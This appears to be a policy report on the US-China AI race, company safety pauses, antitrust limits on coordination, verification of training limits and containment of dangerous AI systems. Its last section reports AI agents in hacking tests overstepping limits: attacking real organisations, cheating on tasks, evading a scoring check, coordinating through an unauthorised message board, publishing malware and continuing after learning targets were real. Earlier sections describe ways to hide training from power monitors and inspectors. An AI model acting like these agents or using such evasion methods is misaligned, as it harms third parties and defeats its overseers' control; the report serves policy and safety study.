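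At the higher risks, a state whose rival holds back should hold back too, because holding back yields 0.50 and racing yields 0.28. But if its rival races, it should race as well. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one results depends on how much the states trust each other. A state should hold back if it is at least 52% confident that its rival will. If the risk when both race rose above about 25%, holding back would be better even against a rival that raced.

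Verification helps in both versions. At the higher risks, a state that spots cheating in time can start racing too and avoid the worst result, which makes trusting its rival less dangerous. At the lower risks, cheating stops being worthwhile if the other state has at least a 21% chance of catching it early enough to make the race even again. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement with reliable checks would be more stable, since a state that cheated would find it harder to build a large lead.

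Researchers disagree about whether states must race mostly because they disagree about what to put in such a table. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. This formula leaves out disasters that hurt both states, so under it, slowing down can only make a state less secure. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) gives the shared danger much more weight and concludes that the race is a trust dilemma, like the second version of the game.

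*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, is the most detailed attempt to map these cases. It lets one state be ahead and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Besides the three patterns in the worked example, it finds a fourth, in which the leader pauses out of caution and the state behind races to overtake it. It also finds that rivals who are nearly level are the most likely to race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some evidence that players who fall behind take more risks. A pause by the United States alone could therefore tempt China to cut back on safety, unless China's leaders also feared a disaster.

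Decision-makers' beliefs about the risk matter more than the true risk, which nobody knows. In the worked example, a state stops wanting to race against a restrained rival once it believes the risk from a single racer is above 8.3%. Published estimates of the risk of catastrophe fall on both sides of that figure, and President Trump has called the danger a hoax. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing and cite a survey in which 64% of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. That fear matters only if it changes the minds of the few people who decide whether to race.

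The case for restraint also depends on restraint being safer than racing. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on this. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states can't tell what their rivals have, so a fast and open race might be more stable than a slow one. Miles Brundage answers that competition is already making companies neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument is weaker if rivals hide their progress, which competition gives them strong reason to do.

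### Would China overtake a slower United States?

If the United States slowed its AI development, how soon China would catch up depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American progress. A common fear is that China would continue at its present speed. Suppose both countries are advancing at the same pace, with the United States seven months ahead, and the United States then slows to half its pace. China would draw level after 14 months if it kept its pace, but after 28 months if it slowed by a quarter.

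A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese AI developers rely heavily on "drafting", a term from cycling, where a rider saves energy by following close behind another. It estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind the leading models and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. Developers can draft through distillation, by copying proven methods, by stealing secrets or by waiting until training data becomes cheaper.

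The estimate of the current lag relies on Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average. The estimate of the lag without drafting relies on work by the Institute for Progress. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation reduces this lead by about half.

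ChinaTalk then considers two kinds of American slowdown. In the first, the law restricts what developers can use, such as how much computing power they have or how far they can automate research with AI. The United States would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so by the institute's method each doubling corresponds to a little over three months. A rule that halved American computing power would remove about half of the present lead. But if the rule also kept American computing power from growing while China's continued to grow, the lead would keep shrinking.

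In the second scenario, developers keep building new models but wait longer to release them. Chinese developers would then have only older models to learn from, and the true gap might stay the same or even widen. According to the analysis, this isn't pacing, because capabilities would keep growing inside the companies. Fudenberg and Koh's model also suggests that the longer companies keep their models private, the harder it is for a competitor to tell whether they are really showing restraint.

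The evidence for these figures is thin. The institute calibrated its estimate of distillation against a few cases, such as experiments with DeepSeek's R1. Epoch AI counts from public release, although American companies often use their best models internally for months first. For that reason, the ChinaTalk analysis offers a personal estimate that adds two months to the American lead. It also suggests that drafting is worth more than distillation alone. Both corrections would make the lag longer than the headline figures.

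Competitors would still benefit from a leading developer's progress in some ways if it delayed its releases. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that researchers move between companies and that just knowing something is possible encourages others to try it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

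American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. But a customer who uses Claude for programming can still see the code it writes and the tools it uses, and a competitor can train on those. If the safeguards work, China's lag should grow towards 13 months even without an American slowdown. The United States would have more time to spend on safety, but delaying releases would then do less to hold China back.

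There are early signs of this. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.AI (Zhipu) missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because of safeguards against distillation, and that new US limits on rented computing power could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. These accounts come from anonymous sources, and Moonshot denies that Kimi K3 owes its performance to distillation. Kyle Chan of Brookings says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that losing distillation mainly slows updates to existing models, while losing rented chips slows the training of new flagships.

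Other estimates also put China's lag at about a year or less. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* put it at three to six months in May 2025. Chris McGuire, in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, cites a joint American and British government assessment that Kimi K3 was about six months behind in cyber capabilities. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, mentions a lag of up to nine months, and Amodei's range is six to twelve months.

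A lead of this size leaves room for a slowdown of some months without China's agreement, but it is far too short if safety research needs years. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it does need years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race.

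American politicians may never use even their months-long lead over China to slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Evaluations kept showing China months behind, yet people kept describing it as catching up. A government that never specifies how big a lead it needs can postpone a slowdown indefinitely.

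### What companies did under pressure

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it changed this policy so that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, since the leader in that model can be only as careful as its lead allows.

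Even so, both Anthropic and OpenAI held back later in the year, though none of their pauses stopped everything.

| Step | What the company stopped | What continued or followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | Release of its Mythos model | Release in June |
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August | Release of GPT-6 Astra from 3 September |
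| OpenAI, September | Other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| OpenAI, October | Planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release of its successor the next month |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next flagship, and general release of new frontier models | Smaller research runs and sales of existing models |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the August pause. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). This was real restraint, because OpenAI could have made money from the finished model. But the company had a new flagship on sale within weeks, so shelving one model didn't interrupt the race for long.

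Anthropic's delay is harder to judge. The company says no incident prompted it, and UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. It adds that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its public share offering, so the delay cost it no sales at that point. The post still concludes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

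Competitors didn't wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and a Google employee had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. In a post that Tech Trenches quotes, Amodei said that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back.

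Competition evidently hasn't stopped companies from pausing for weeks or from withholding a model they consider unsafe, but it does seem to limit how long they wait. A company only a few months ahead can wait six weeks, but one that has already lost its lead may decide that even six weeks is too long.

### The obstacle to slowing down together

AI companies could delay new models for longer if they all agreed to, but American antitrust law, chiefly the Sherman Act of 1890, restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. An agreement to delay could look like an ordinary cartel, even if the companies made it for safety.

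In September, Amodei said the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, replied that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been discussing safety for several weeks and needed no waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Both could be right, because talking about safety is much easier to defend under antitrust law than agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

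Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* uses a 2014 policy from the two federal antitrust agencies to explain the difference between sharing safety information and coordinating development. The policy lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, such as how to recognise an attack. It doesn't settle whether they can coordinate the pace of AI development, the capabilities of their models or the timing of releases. By analogy, two developers could probably warn each other about a new jailbreak, but it's much less certain whether they could agree not to start a large training run before March.

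*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI development. The plaintiffs base their case on public statements, including Amodei's that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Public support for a shared goal doesn't prove that the companies agreed on anything. Still, the lawsuit gives executives a reason to be careful about saying they will slow down if others do, and competitors in a trust dilemma need to hear that assurance from each other.

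In speeches, the Trump administration has rebuffed requests for an antitrust exemption, though no formal ruling against them has come to light. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that asking for regulation and an exemption together "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies want protection from newcomers. He described this suspicion as a personal opinion. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This request goes well beyond a waiver that would only let companies talk to each other, which strengthens Ferguson's objection.

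Developers that want to work together on safety have options besides an antitrust waiver. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered to meet with any frontier developer that has a concrete concern, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance. Companies can also ask the department to review a planned collaboration in advance. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing options like these allow more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

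A statute like the one Amodei proposed in November would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the law rather than a deal with its competitors. Unlike a waiver, it would also bind companies that don't want to slow down. Until Congress passes such a statute, a developer that wants to delay a model can safely do so only by deciding alone, without knowing whether anyone else will wait.

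## Can limits on training be verified?

An American law could make every American developer wait, but the US and Chinese governments would each want to know whether the other country's developers were waiting. Verification means checking this without relying on the other side's word. To verify a limit on training, inspectors would have to find existing AI chips, track new ones, check what the chips in known data centres are doing, and look for undeclared data centres.

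*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) concludes that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, July 2025) describes six kinds of check: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three rely on people and need little preparation. Cheats could probably get around the technical ones until engineers have done much more work on them. The two studies are not fully independent, since Miles Brundage worked on both and Scher of MIRI co-authored the first study.

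Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed would do about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in two months, four times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty prohibits training. Their cautious optimism therefore doesn't apply to limits as low as MIRI's.

### Finding and tracking the chips

Outsiders can already trace most AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite Epoch AI's records, which link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which draws on permits, company documents and satellite images, covers only about 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could account for all but around a million of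 the remaining 4.5 million. A tenth of that million, if they matched the H100's performance and someone gathered them in one place, could do 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours.

Governments could do better than Epoch AI because they can demand sales records and enter buildings. MIRI's draft would have each member submit a register of its larger clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Owners would give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had overseen their destruction, so that a company couldn't report chips as scrap and then hide them.

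New chips are easier to track because they come from so few factories. TSMC makes most AI processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply most of that memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could track each chip from the factory to its data centre, and that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. But China makes AI chips too, so inspectors would also need access to its factories. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. Under the present export controls, nobody tracks chips after they are sold, so some are smuggled.

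### Telling training from ordinary use

If a company declares that a data centre only answers customers' requests, inspectors could check this with a power meter on the supply cable, secured against tampering. When chips train a model together, they all calculate for a fraction of a second, exchange their results and start the next step, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Answering customers' requests doesn't produce this steady rhythm, because the mix of requests keeps changing.

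Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their method follows the rhythm even when it drifts because chips overheat or a slow chip delays the others. With five minutes of readings, it caught at least 96% of training runs and gave a false alarm 1% of the time.

They then tested eight ways to hide the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, training this way also took between 93% and 267% more computation to get the same result.

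The day-long test had a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, so inspectors who ran it daily at 1,000 honest data centres would have to investigate about one false alarm a day. The power readings came from a mathematical model rather than a real data centre, which is the larger weakness. Other equipment that works in regular cycles could also set off the alarm.

Power readings reveal much less about how much computing has taken place. The same team measured this on Nvidia A100 chips for *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). The energy an operation needs depends on the format of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. A cheat can do the declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the saved energy on hidden work:

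most hidden work = (declared work × (highest − lowest energy per operation) + uncertainty about overhead) / lowest energy per hidden operation

As an invented example, suppose a company declares 100 units of work that could each take between 1.0 and 1.4 joules, and a hidden unit takes at least 0.8 joules. Even if inspectors knew exactly how much energy went on cooling and other overhead, the company could hide up to 50 units (100 × 0.4 / 0.8) if its chips had enough spare computing time.

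On the A100s, the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chips' full declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs faster. That is a worst case, but a schedule designed to use the same energy as honest work could still hide at least 41%. With the tightest extra restrictions, including the right to rerun the declared work, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9%. If the same held for 100,000 H100s, that share of their peak capacity would be enough for 10²⁴ operations in about two days.

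Inspectors would therefore need to see some of the work. They could rerun random parts of a declared training run and check that the results match. But that requires the developer's code and data, which no company wants to show a rival state. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), by one of the Oxford researchers, describes a partial solution called confidential computing, in which a program that both sides have inspected examines secret data inside a protected chip and releases only the answer. The non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a version of it, and Nvidia's recent chips support the technique.

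Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models but isn't confident it would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. For state secrets, he suggests a neutral data centre that both sides guard. The developer's chips would produce a short code from the data at the time of training. If the developer later brought different data to the neutral site, the code wouldn't match. Nobody has built such a site, and engineers still have to show that it could keep both sides' secrets.

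### Building the checks into the chips

The idea of using chips to help enforce the rules goes back at least to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It argued that export controls must be very broad to work on their own, which hurts American firms and encourages other countries to build supply chains without them. Chips that could prove how their owners used them might allow more selective rules.

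The simplest such check confirms where a chip is. The chip answers a coded message from a trusted server, and the server times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip was in Malaysia rather than China. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that chip owners could use location reports to prove they hadn't passed chips to forbidden buyers. One of the bills before Congress would require such reports. But a location check doesn't show what a chip is computing.

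A chip could keep a record of its work and sign it with a secret key, so that inspectors would notice any later change to the record. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a separate processor on the same device that makes verifiable claims about what the AI chip has done and will do. The processor could show, for example, that a chip will not join a larger cluster. An operating licence goes further by disabling the chip unless someone renews the licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which thousands of small security blocks on each chip all check for a valid licence, so that an attacker can't disable the system at a single point.

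All these mechanisms require inspectors to trust the chip. Chinese inspectors would have to believe that Nvidia hadn't hidden anything in the chip's design, and American inspectors would have to believe the same of Huawei. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveyed ways to protect chips from tampering during design and production and found that no single technique is enough.

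New chip designs would also take years to replace a meaningful share of those in use. Devices outside the chip look more promising for a first agreement. Harack and colleagues think focused work might produce and install them in as little as several months. These devices don't require the most advanced factories, so two rivals could manufacture them together and check every step. Both sides should first pay people to try to defeat the devices, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends for any verification system.

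### Looking for hidden data centres

Meters and devices help only where inspectors know there are chips to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect verification to fail first at finding hidden chips. Smaller data centres are harder to detect, but even a small one can do a great deal of training. The times in this table assume that the chips run at 40% of peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | What outsiders could notice | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
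|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Power use of about 100 megawatts and heavy cooling | 7 hours | 289 days |
| 10,000 | Cooling equipment unusual for a building of its size | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | Almost nothing; it fits in a 12-metre container | 289 days | about 800 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest data centre that can be detected in practice has about 10,000 H100-equivalents and draws some 10 megawatts. In one test on satellite images, a computer program recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records are also of limited help, because smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines draw constant power too. The United States has 137 known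 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 megawatts.

A high limit on training is easier to verify than a low one, but it permits far more powerful models. A data centre too small to find reliably could exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within days. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need eight years to reach that level, so today's methods could probably enforce this limit unless someone hid a much larger site.

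Deliberate concealment makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that someone could technically hide 100,000 H100s under the sea, but that the cluster would need constant repairs, which are extremely difficult there. It argues that disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building would be easier, because deliveries and staff would attract no attention.

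Inspectors would probably need a tip to identify such a building. Suppose each employee has an independent 2% chance of reporting a secret project each year. A project with 50 employees would then have a 64% chance of exposure each year, and one with 10 employees would have an 18% chance. A government could make exposure much less likely by hiring only people it trusted.

A tip can lead to a challenge inspection, in which inspectors demand access to a suspected site at short notice. If a project takes months, tips and inspections might provide the 21% chance of timely detection that was enough to deter cheating in the simple two-state race. But 10,000 H100s can exceed MIRI's limit in three days, so tips and inspections would probably come too late to stop them.

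### How fast better algorithms weaken a limit

MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored because they train slowly. At 40% of its rated speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a 16-chip cluster would take 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP and five years to perform 10²⁴. At full speed, it would take a week and two years, respectively.

Better algorithms shorten these times. If the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, after three years it will be a twenty-seventh of today's level. In 67 days, the same 16 chips could then match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today. The threefold yearly fall is a historical average, and progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

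The next table shows how much the rate matters. Only the threefold rate comes from a published estimate. The others are assumptions.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time for 16 H100s after three years | Largest cluster that would still need five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 226 days | 2 H100s |
| 3-fold | 67 days | 0.6 of an H100 |
| 5-fold | 14 days | 0.13 of an H100 |
| 10-fold | under 2 days | 0.016 of an H100 |

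If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after three years inspectors would have to monitor clusters with less computing power than a single H100 to keep the original level of protection. Harack and colleagues note that the best gaming cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so inspectors would soon have to monitor home computers. MIRI wants to restrict research on algorithms to avoid this.

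Whether governments need a research ban depends on how long the limit on training has to last. For a halt of several decades, they would need one at every rate in the table. Even if the computation needed to train a given model only halved each year, after ten years 16 H100s could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model in under two days. For a two-year limit, the answer depends on the rate. At the end of it, the same cluster would still need 201 days if the computation needed fell threefold each year, but only 18 days if it fell tenfold. Advocates of pacing can therefore do without a research ban only if algorithms improve fairly slowly.

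The past rate of improvement may not continue under a treaty. Researchers achieved it while their computing power for experiments grew every year, so a limit on training might slow progress. AI that helps with research could speed it up.

The capability in this example isn't alarming in itself either, since people can already download models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Better algorithms matter more when someone has a large hidden cluster. Today, the 10,000 H100s would need eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 107 days after three years.

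### Training at many sites and running models for longer

A cheat could also divide the chips among many small sites. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices. If they worked together without losing efficiency, they could do 10²⁴ operations in 18 days, compared with five years for one cluster alone. At half that efficiency, they would need 36 days. MIRI's draft counts chips that work together as a single cluster wherever they are, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would have to discover that the sites were connected.

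Slow connections are the main obstacle to training one model across several sites. A model with 10 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes and takes 160 seconds to send at one gigabit a second. If the sites exchanged weights after every one-second training step, they would spend almost all their time waiting. Exchanging them every two hours would use only about 2% of their time, though the model might learn less from each step. Harack and colleagues assume that training with such infrequent exchanges will work with little loss, because they want their plans to succeed even under pessimistic conditions. They therefore conclude that inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Chip tracking is the best defence, since anyone training this way would still have to acquire 1,600 H100s.

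A limit on training also doesn't cover the gains a model can make by working longer on each question. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 10% of its attempts, and a computer can recognise a correct answer. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 88%. This takes 20 times as much computing, but none of it changes the model's weights, so MIRI's draft wouldn't count it as training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to OpenAI's o-series, early models that improved by reasoning for longer.

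A power meter wouldn't help here, because it would correctly show that nobody was training a model. Inspectors would have to check what models do for their users. Baker and colleagues think rerunning samples of the models' work could make this possible, but operators would have to store sensitive records of prompts and answers, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

### What inspectors could count in earlier treaties

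The IAEA's inspectors, who monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities, look for a fixed quantity of plutonium, 8 kilograms, which they treat as enough for one weapon. That amount will still be about enough for a bomb in ten years, but the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling.

Nuclear inspectors had a fixed quantity to count and still missed a major programme in Iraq. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted the IAEA to its declared sites while it secretly worked on enriching uranium. Inspectors learned the extent of this work only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a stronger model agreement that gives it access to more places and information, but only in countries that accept it. AI inspectors would likewise learn little about undeclared data centres from accurate records of declared ones.

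Chemical weapons are harder to control because many of their ingredients have ordinary industrial uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention still achieved a great deal by requiring members to declare their weapons and factories. Members declared 97 production facilities, and by 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. But Syria, which joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, had not declared everything. UN-backed investigators later found that its government had used the nerve agent sarin in 2017. The convention lets any member request a challenge inspection, but none ever has.

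*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a study of past security agreements, notes that some created institutions to monitor compliance while others relied on members to comply voluntarily. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then built up a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Moscow blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

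If each of its many employees had an independent 2% chance of speaking out, the programme should have come to light within its first year. It stayed largely hidden for well over a decade because staff had no safe way to report it and faced severe punishment if they tried. An AI agreement that relied on whistleblowers would have to protect Chinese and American engineers who gave information to foreign inspectors, which both governments would normally prosecute as espionage.

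## Can dangerous systems be contained?

Even if inspectors found every chip, they would not know whether the AI systems running on them were contained. Containment requires developers to keep a running system inside its test environment and protect the weights from theft. It also requires someone to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading through open-weight releases or distillation.

### Tests that reached real targets

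Developers test a model's hacking skills in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer whose programs shouldn't be able to affect anything outside it. They usually switch off the public product's safeguards to measure what the model could do without them. In 2026 several such tests led to attacks on real organisations. The table compares three sets of cases, using OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) with its September follow-up, and the *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

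| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Dozens of servers at Hugging Face and a research cluster at OpenAI | Seven test runs in four incidents | 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| Time to detection | Eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began | Up to about seven months | Up to three days |
| Stated cause | Models cheated on tasks that seemed impossible, and nobody was monitoring their reasoning | A misconfiguration left the internet open; the models reasoned with bias and acted recklessly | Tasks were hard and sometimes misconfigured, with open internet access and no live monitoring |
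| Main remedies | Tighter isolation, and monitoring of reasoning whenever the strongest models use tools in training or tests | Live monitoring, and security requirements for outside partners | Network limits, live monitoring, and checks that tasks are solvable |

OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and agents stuck on these began to look for answers on other companies' systems. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board. He and two METR employees spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's full report.

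The attack wasn't useful for the test. Most of the agents had already got the expected answers by cheating, but they had read that the scoring program also checked how a model found its answer. They kept attacking Hugging Face to get around this check, which OpenAI's own version of the program didn't include. Some agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. Others dropped their objections after another agent told them to go ahead.

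OpenAI had early warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. The staff who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. They repaired the affected service and resumed testing, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

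OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it hadn't switched them on for these tests. It says the current version of the monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software around the public ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Both figures come from OpenAI's own tests after the break-in, when it knew what to look for.

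Anthropic checked its records after OpenAI's disclosure. It had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Another, Mythos 5, published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic found the first three incidents within a day of starting its review, although the earliest of them dated from April. Neither of the two victims it could initially reach had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

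In July Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew part of that explanation after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and gave it stronger signs that the targets were real. The model continued much as before until the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model that had stopped by itself in the original test continued its attack in most reruns. Anthropic concluded that its models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them finish the task.

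AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave the models it tested internet access. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) describes follow-up studies published on 23 October. Mythos 5 often continued even after researchers told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. It began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's reruns, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Training can evidently make a large difference, but developers can't rely on a model to stop when it learns that the harm is real.

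A Meta model also hacked a real company during a safety test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The article attributes such incidents to weaknesses in the supply chain for safety tests, since one partner built all four tests in which Anthropic's models misbehaved. This doesn't explain the attack on Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's own environment, or AISI's case.

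The number of other incidents is unclear. In September Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands. Most could be minor. Anthropic scanned 481 million records, sent 9.2 million of them for a closer look and found nothing else as serious as its four known cases.

Developers also decide what the public hears. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited weeks to disclose that its agents had used the wiki as a message board. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued the company over at least 80 alleged incidents, some involving Australian government websites, according to the Russian edition of Inc. (2026). The state says OpenAI notified dozens of organisations of intrusions and that most of these had never been made public. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and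 says the suit singles it out for a problem that all large developers share.

A UN scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI's agents met part of that definition, because the company failed to constrain them for days. None of the incidents shows a system surviving a determined attempt to stop it. AISI ended every run within an hour of its alert, and OpenAI began stopping its test on the day its alarm went off. OpenAI's technical report found "little evidence" that the agents tried to thwart people, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026). The agents got back onto the internet after the repairs in early July, but staff were fixing an outage at the time and had let the tests resume.

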